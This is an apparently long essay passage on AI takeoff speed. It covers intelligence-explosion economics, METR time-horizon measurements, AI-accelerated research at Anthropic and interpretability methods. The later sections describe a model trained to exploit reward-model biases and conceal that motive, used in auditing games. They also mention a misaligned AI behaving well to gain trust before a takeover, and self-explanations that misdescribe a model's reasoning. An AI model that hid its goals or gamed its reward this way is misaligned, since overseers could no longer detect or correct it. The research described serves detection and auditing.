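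An r below 1 is only partly reassuring, because automation would also suddenly increase research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this increase from tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than current systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ.

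Suppose the new workforce initially cut the doubling time from twelve months to one, and r was only 0.5. The next four doublings would take one, two, four and eight months. The fifth would take sixteen, longer than before automation, so the speedup would be over. But by then, four years of progress at the old pace would have happened in fifteen months.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models by comparing growth in the number of research papers with improvements in software. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields start at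 0.73 and 0.38, so the loop could plausibly die out in those fields.

Chan and colleagues averaged the parameters behind these estimates, getting λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

One reason to doubt this calculation is that a λ of 1.4 means doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, while economists usually assume it less than doubles progress. But setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r only lengthens the 17 months to about 23. A more serious problem is that the original series reaches infinity after about 19 months. The tenfold acceleration comes only two months earlier, when whatever limit eventually stops the process might well be slowing it already.

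Counting papers is also a poor way to measure research effort. Researchers have built language models using important ideas from computer vision, and the language-model count leaves out the papers those ideas came from. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. In a year its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method leaves out ideas from outside the company. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

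Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. AI companies have increased their computing power throughout the period, and some software improvements give large gains only in big training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives fairly small gains in small runs. If computing power stopped growing, such improvements might help much less than the historical record suggests. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also measure the number of researchers better than their quality, which matters because even many mediocre researchers may never be able to replace one exceptional researcher.

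Even with perfect data, the model might not apply to AI research. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An AI workforce might grow a hundredfold in a year or two, and nobody has observed a research workforce growing that fast.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) develops a more practical version of Ngo's test. It multiplies three numbers: the effect of research effort on software, the effect of better software on AI capability, and the effect of AI capability on research effort. Each is a ratio of percentage changes, and AI capability appears once as a cause and once as an effect, so the scale used to measure it doesn't change the product. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. The paper's rough calculation puts it below 1 so far, though rising. To reach 1, each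 additional point on an index of AI capability would have to make research 15% more productive, and the recent gain has been about 9% at most.

### Whether scarce computing power would block the loop

In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly through better software alone. The most important objection is that AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power. Better software would let a company run more copies of its AI researchers but wouldn't give it more chips, so millions of them might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

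How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, better planning can make up for fewer experiments, and the condition for acceleration is still r above 1. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion would then require improvements to become *easier* to find as software gets better. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

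One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the more strongly the companies shifted towards it in response, the higher σ must be. On this reading, σ is about 2.6, and limited computing power wouldn't stop AI research from accelerating itself.

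Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power has become cheaper. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

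The same data thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, σ would not be affected, but changes in the ratio over the years could invalidate both estimates.

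If raw computing power were the bottleneck, better software could relieve it. Doubling software efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, so both inputs grow together and r above 1 is enough again. This doesn't work if experiments have to grow as large as frontier training runs, because more efficient software gets more out of those runs too, and the company still can't fit in more experiments of that size.

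The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones, and AI might get better at it. But Chan and colleagues consider the question open, and AI companies hold most of the data that could settle it. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each one discovers.

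In the middle case between the two extremes, σ equals 1. More labour always helps, but less than it would if computing power grew too. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the effective r falls to a third of its value. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop dies out.

A bottleneck would not necessarily keep progress slow, though. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines a formula in which thinking replaces experiments slightly less easily than in the middle case (σ is about 0.83). Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, but at that speed, a year of progress at today's rate would take about 12 days. The bottleneck would have to be much tighter to keep takeoff slow, as in Whitfill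 and Wu's second estimate.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The simple model assumes that AI can do all of the research. If it can't, more copies may not help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let the same computers do more AI research, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can do. All of the tasks have to be done, so if only people could choose the right experiments, a million AI programmers would still have to wait for them. The loop therefore needs AI to become more capable as well as more efficient.

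Partial automation could produce a spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two use equal amounts of computing power, reducing one process's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. After that, progress depends on the process AI can't improve.

The acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, while progress stayed slow in less orderly work. Such an AI would not be superintelligent, but it might still be dangerous, because AI can also practise breaking into computers with quick and clear feedback.

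### The case against a singularity

The singularity hypothesis is roughly the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended an influential argument for it, and the philosopher David Thorstad is a prominent critic. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts Thorstad's 2024 work among sceptical analyses that argue the case for a singularity often relies on poorly supported premises about rapidly accelerating growth or about what intelligence would achieve in practice.

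On growth, the sceptics are right that the evidence is thin. In the economists' model, even a fully automated loop fizzles out if r is below 1, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, was therefore too certain when he wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But the fact that ideas get harder to find isn't enough to rule out an explosion, because the parameter β already accounts for it and some estimates of r are still above 1.

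A growth model is less help in answering the doubt about what intelligence can achieve. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Chan and colleagues accept that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Even if AI software improved explosively, the physical world could therefore change much more slowly, which would give people more time to respond to new weapons or robot factories than to new AI models.

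Ngo's argument can withstand most of this, because it doesn't depend on a singularity. A feedback loop that sped up research for only a few years could still produce a takeoff too fast for governments to handle.

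## How fast AI has developed since 2020

People have measured how fast AI has improved so far, although we can't determine from growth models how fast it will improve. The most widely cited measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a small classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a version of the set with 228 tasks.

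METR then recruits software engineers and times them on the tasks, usually with about four attempts at each, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it could not get usable times, so it relied on an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts each task several times on its own. METR records only whether the model succeeds, not how long it takes.

The next step is to fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, increases:

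log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how much harder tasks become for the model each time their length doubles. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. For example, if α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same model would fail at about 27% of tasks that take a person 64 minutes and succeed at about 27% of tasks that take 17 hours. So a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for four hours, a common misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in January.

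Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. The curve-fitting doesn't use the dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a steady trend.

### From seconds to a working day and beyond

A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. When Ngo wrote in 2020, the leading language model was GPT-3, which had a time horizon of seconds. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

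The table shows some later estimates. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
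| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November 2026, the doubling time for models' horizons had fallen to about 3.6 months, and public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have grown from one hour in early 2025 to only about eight hours by then.

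### How reliable the trend is

The widening intervals in the table reflect a shortage of very long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The best models could also do nearly everything in the set, which makes it hard to tell which model is better.

METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. When it changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

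The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted in November, treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. METR averages only successful human attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures as well raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that lengthens all the horizons by the same proportion doesn't affect their growth rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to better engineers, which could change the doubling time.

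An extra hour of human time also doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may exaggerate progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can't explain the growth since then, because all the leading models were already past that range.

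The more important limitation is that a program can mark most of METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where results may take months and still be ambiguous. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do any 27-hour research task.

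### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Companies use their newest models internally before the public can test them, so progress may show up late in public models. In autumn 2026, METR studied this from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that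 person's work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

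When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

METR guessed that AI doing research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026)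 reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important claims, including that nothing seems likely to slow the process down.

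The assessment also shows that information can reach the public late. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

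Public models don't show all of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and otherwise continued at the old rate, but the internal models rule this out.

### What faster coding says about research

The acceleration implies that AI is speeding up individual researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Capabilities depend on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods. Since compute has not been growing faster, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI has sped up only the work, the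 work must have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's rough guess is ten times, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. But squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast and all of that came from AI, squaring would give about a twofold speedup.

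Staff reports are weak evidence in any case. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. In METR's own randomised trial in early 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is weak evidence of their present effect, but people may still misjudge it.

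Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate productivity. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, then under a standard economic model they are about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). But AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people ask it for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after removing the excess is hardly useful, researchers are only about 1.5 times as productive.

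Productivity estimates also depend on what "more productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition: employees are four times as productive with AI if the company would be equally happy to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, a fourfold gain from Mythos is very unlikely by that standard. Cotra's later estimate of a tenfold gain uses much the same standard, so the two estimates do disagree, though the models had improved in the meantime.

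METR's main measurement avoids much of this dispute because it measures how quickly the finished models improve, rather than counting code or opinions. Useless code therefore shouldn't raise it. Its weakness is that it relies on benchmarks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

### Nearer automation, or a likelier explosion

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson finds strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He warns against treating these two conclusions from METR's findings as one.

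Davidson divides the feedback loop, with computing power held fixed, into three stages:

1. **More capable AI does more research work.** A moderate rise in the capabilities index went with a large rise in useful labour, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before.
2. **More research work leads to more research overall, even without more computing power.** Progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest view, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing, but a shortage could still appear later. Some methods may also work only in ever larger training runs.
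3. **More research produces more capable AI.** Some recent progress came easily, especially from reinforcement learning, so Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he believed.

METR attributes the acceleration to AI's labour. Davidson argues that if this is wrong, research must have become more productive for some other reason, which would strengthen the third stage instead of the first.

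Still, the evidence on the second stage is thin. In Davidson's earlier formula, scarce compute limits the speedup to about 30 times, but that limit would have little visible effect at a speedup of two. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, it might be compatible even with a tight bottleneck. Davidson is unsure whether an explosion will happen. But he expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without one, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

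### AI as normal technology

All these tests measure what AI can do in a laboratory or on a set of tasks. Some critics think the speed that matters is how fast people put AI to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because people kept control of them as tools, even though both changed the world. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products across the economy. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if methods improve quickly.

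AI products lag behind AI methods because a product that works most of the time is often not good enough. Self-driving cars, for example, had to gain experience on real roads, and developers could not speed this up much without endangering people. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

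Even after a product is available, adoption takes time because organisations have to change. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the big gains came only when owners rebuilt them around production lines. People also take longer to use a technology heavily than to try it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

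The essay also bears on the last step of Ngo's argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, humans owe their power mainly to technology, and AI is more technology for them to use. They argue that an AI would get power only if people gave it access and authority, or failed to stop it from taking them. They would therefore concentrate on preventing AI from gaining power, with ordinary methods such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI, and think companies will want this because an AI that nobody can control is a poor product.

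Narayanan and Kapoor find catastrophic misalignment speculative for a similar reason. They argue that an AI has to prove reliable in many less important jobs before anyone lets it run something important, and that a system that interpreted its instructions absurdly would fail long before then. But an AI that behaved well only to gain trust could pass all those trials, as happens in Christiano's story. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Their argument therefore depends on people being able to detect deception, and on companies waiting for proof of reliability when a rival may not.

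### Adoption in 2026

Slow adoption should be least of a problem in software, because programmers took up AI early and get it over connections they already have. Even so, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise as much as coding activity either. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because a release also needs someone to decide what is worth building, test it and take responsibility for the result, and those jobs had not sped up nearly as much.

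A large organisation can still change quickly when its managers insist. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not have to undo a larger share of them. The company reorganised much of its work in far less than a generation, though the study doesn't show that its products became twice as good.

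Spending on AI has also grown rapidly, which suggests that adoption has not been slow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, did about as badly as the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted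 that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

These results are strong evidence against people who doubted that AI would keep improving. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had distinguished what AI can do from how widely it is used. A hundred billion dollars in revenue is only about a third of one per cent of American GDP. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks, though he welcomed the attempt to measure them.

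Forecasts that look wrong early can also turn out to be close. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she thought this was much too low because of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but in November METR reported 27 hours, close to her January forecast. The comparison is loose because METR had moved to harder tasks in between.

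The case for slow adoption applies least to AI research itself. A developer can start using a new model the day it works, without having to satisfy hospital regulators or replace many old machines, and its employees are experts in using it. METR's findings suggest that this is already happening. So AI could become far more capable while most of the economy had barely adapted to the previous generation. Slow adoption would delay such an AI's access to the factories, robots or people it would need to act through, but it would not necessarily give people more time to study the system before it became dangerous.

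### Ngo's expectations, six years on

Ngo's doubt about a sudden jump has held up well. Time horizons grew through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and even a step up at Mythos would be small compared with the jumps in the most extreme takeoff stories. But one of his reasons, that computing power would keep progress smooth, is now less reassuring, because METR doesn't think faster growth in compute explains the recent acceleration.

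He was also right to be careful about generalising from games. Mathematics and programming have turned out to be rather like games, because a model can practise them constantly and get immediate feedback on whether it succeeded. Research judgement has improved more slowly.

If METR is even roughly right, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic before it could do the most important parts by itself. That would rule out a possibility Ngo left open, that recursive improvement might make little difference until AI was already superintelligent.

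He also thought a takeoff of under a decade was fairly plausible. Nobody can test that yet, partly because people disagree about whether takeoff has begun. But the time horizon has grown from seconds to more than a day in six years, and AI is now helping to speed up the rest of its development. A takeoff lasting several decades therefore looks much less likely than it did in 2020.

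## Transparency: reading what happens inside a model

If AI can go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within a few years, people need to recognise a dangerous system before it acts, since they may have no time to respond afterwards. Their ability to do this depends on Ngo's second condition, transparency. *AGI safety from first principles* defines it as being able to understand and predict a system's thoughts and behaviour.

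This definition covers three abilities that don't always go together. The first is predicting behaviour, which sometimes takes very little understanding. Anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. The second is explaining behaviour. Engineers may work out why a model gave one strange answer and still be unable to predict the next. The third is detecting a hidden plan, which requires finding out only that the system intends something it is concealing. A reliable detector would be valuable even if it explained nothing else.

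Detecting hidden plans matters most for takeover, because a patient, misaligned AI would behave well until it tried to take control, and people who judged it by its record would not expect the attempt. Ngo adds that evidence of a hidden plan would help persuade people to act together, and that developers could use this evidence in training.

### Three routes to a transparent system

Ngo takes a list of three approaches from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher now at Anthropic.

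The most direct approach is interpretability, which means building tools to analyse a network after training. Ngo thought this might go better than neuroscience, because brains are hard to measure in fine detail, whereas anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it and change any of them to see what happens. But neuroscientists can study the same kind of brain for decades, while AI designs might change so quickly that old findings become useless. So far the methods have mostly carried over from one model to the next, although researchers usually have to retrain the tools for each new family of models.

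Developers could also train agents to be more open, for example by rewarding them for explaining their thinking or behaving predictably. Ngo notes that, according to some hypotheses, human evolution included similar incentives. He suggests that training many agents together might also create such incentives, if it didn't reward deception too.

Rewarding a model's explanations means rewarding the ones that convince the person giving the reward. Even without any reward for deceiving people, a model's account of itself can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates the answer's rough size and another works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead describes the school method of carrying the one. It probably learned to explain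 arithmetic from people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic in some other way. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while working, may also misdescribe how the model reaches its answer.

The last approach is to design systems that are readable from the start. Ngo's example is AlphaGo, which explores many sequences of moves before choosing one, so an observer can see what it is planning by looking at them. This works because AlphaGo has an exact model of the game, in which each imagined position is a real Go position. A more general agent would have to plan with a compressed picture of the world, which would be harder to read. Ngo also strongly suspected that readable designs would perform worse than opaque ones. He has been right so far, since the leading models of 2026 are all large networks that nobody designed to be readable.

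### From numbers to concepts

Most research has therefore gone into the first approach. It works from activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every piece of text.

A single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept, because networks use many more concepts than they have neurons (the units that produce activations). Networks therefore store concepts as overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the activations for an elephant and a pink ball together are roughly the sum of the activations for each.

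Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could store "elephant" as (1, 0), "pink" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "ball" as (−0.5, −0.87). A pink ball produces (−1, 0), the sum of the patterns for "pink" and "ball". Someone who looked only at the second neuron would see a zero, although both concepts that use it are present. This works as long as few concepts are active at once, but all three together would add up to (0, 0), the same as none of them.

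Researchers call a pattern that stands for one concept a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the features from the mixture. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while using as few features as possible, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given x. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. After training, they read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "Texas" or "rhymes with *it*".

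### Tracing one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't explain. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace most of the neurons, then drew a graph of which features strengthened which others as the model produced a particular answer.

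In the introductory example, the model has to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly gives "Austin". The graph suggested that the model mostly worked this out in steps rather than recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce Austin. There was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

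The graph describes the approximate copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only been repeating a memorised sentence about Dallas, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

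This gives a very clear view of a machine's intermediate thinking, but only for a very short thought. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Their method also doesn't explain how the model moves information from one word to another, which is a large part of what the model does. Anthropic said that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, and an AI agent working on a long task may produce many thousands of words.

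### The search for a planted objective

Testing whether these tools could find a concealed goal is hard because nobody knows whether an ordinary model has one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed this by training a model with a hidden objective and having four human teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public version of the model so that others could repeat the exercise (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

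The original was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained it on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Investigators succeeded if they found the single motive behind this behaviour, which was to please reward models by exploiting their known errors.

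The model was reluctant to admit this when asked, but Anthropic's interpretability methods found features for appeasing the biases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in such results. Automated investigators found the motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate search for the incriminating text. That would be much less useful against a goal a model picked up by accident, since there might be no such text to find.

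The tool Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built themselves, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model receives a list of activations and writes a description of them. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards both for making the reproduction accurate, which they score as follows:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

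A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The second copy could still reproduce the activations almost as well, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

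Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI investigator using the tool found the hidden objective planted in the model in 12% to 15% of attempts, with no access to the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods.

How encouraging 12% is depends on whether investigators can tell which attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of finding the motive, twenty attempts would find it at least once about 94% of the time. But the investigators would then have twenty reports with different conclusions, and in a real audit they would have no known answer to check them against. The attempts also would not be independent, because a weakness in the tool would affect all of them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool on activations from a later stage of the model's computation,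 its descriptions mentioned individual biases but never the motive of pleasing reward models.

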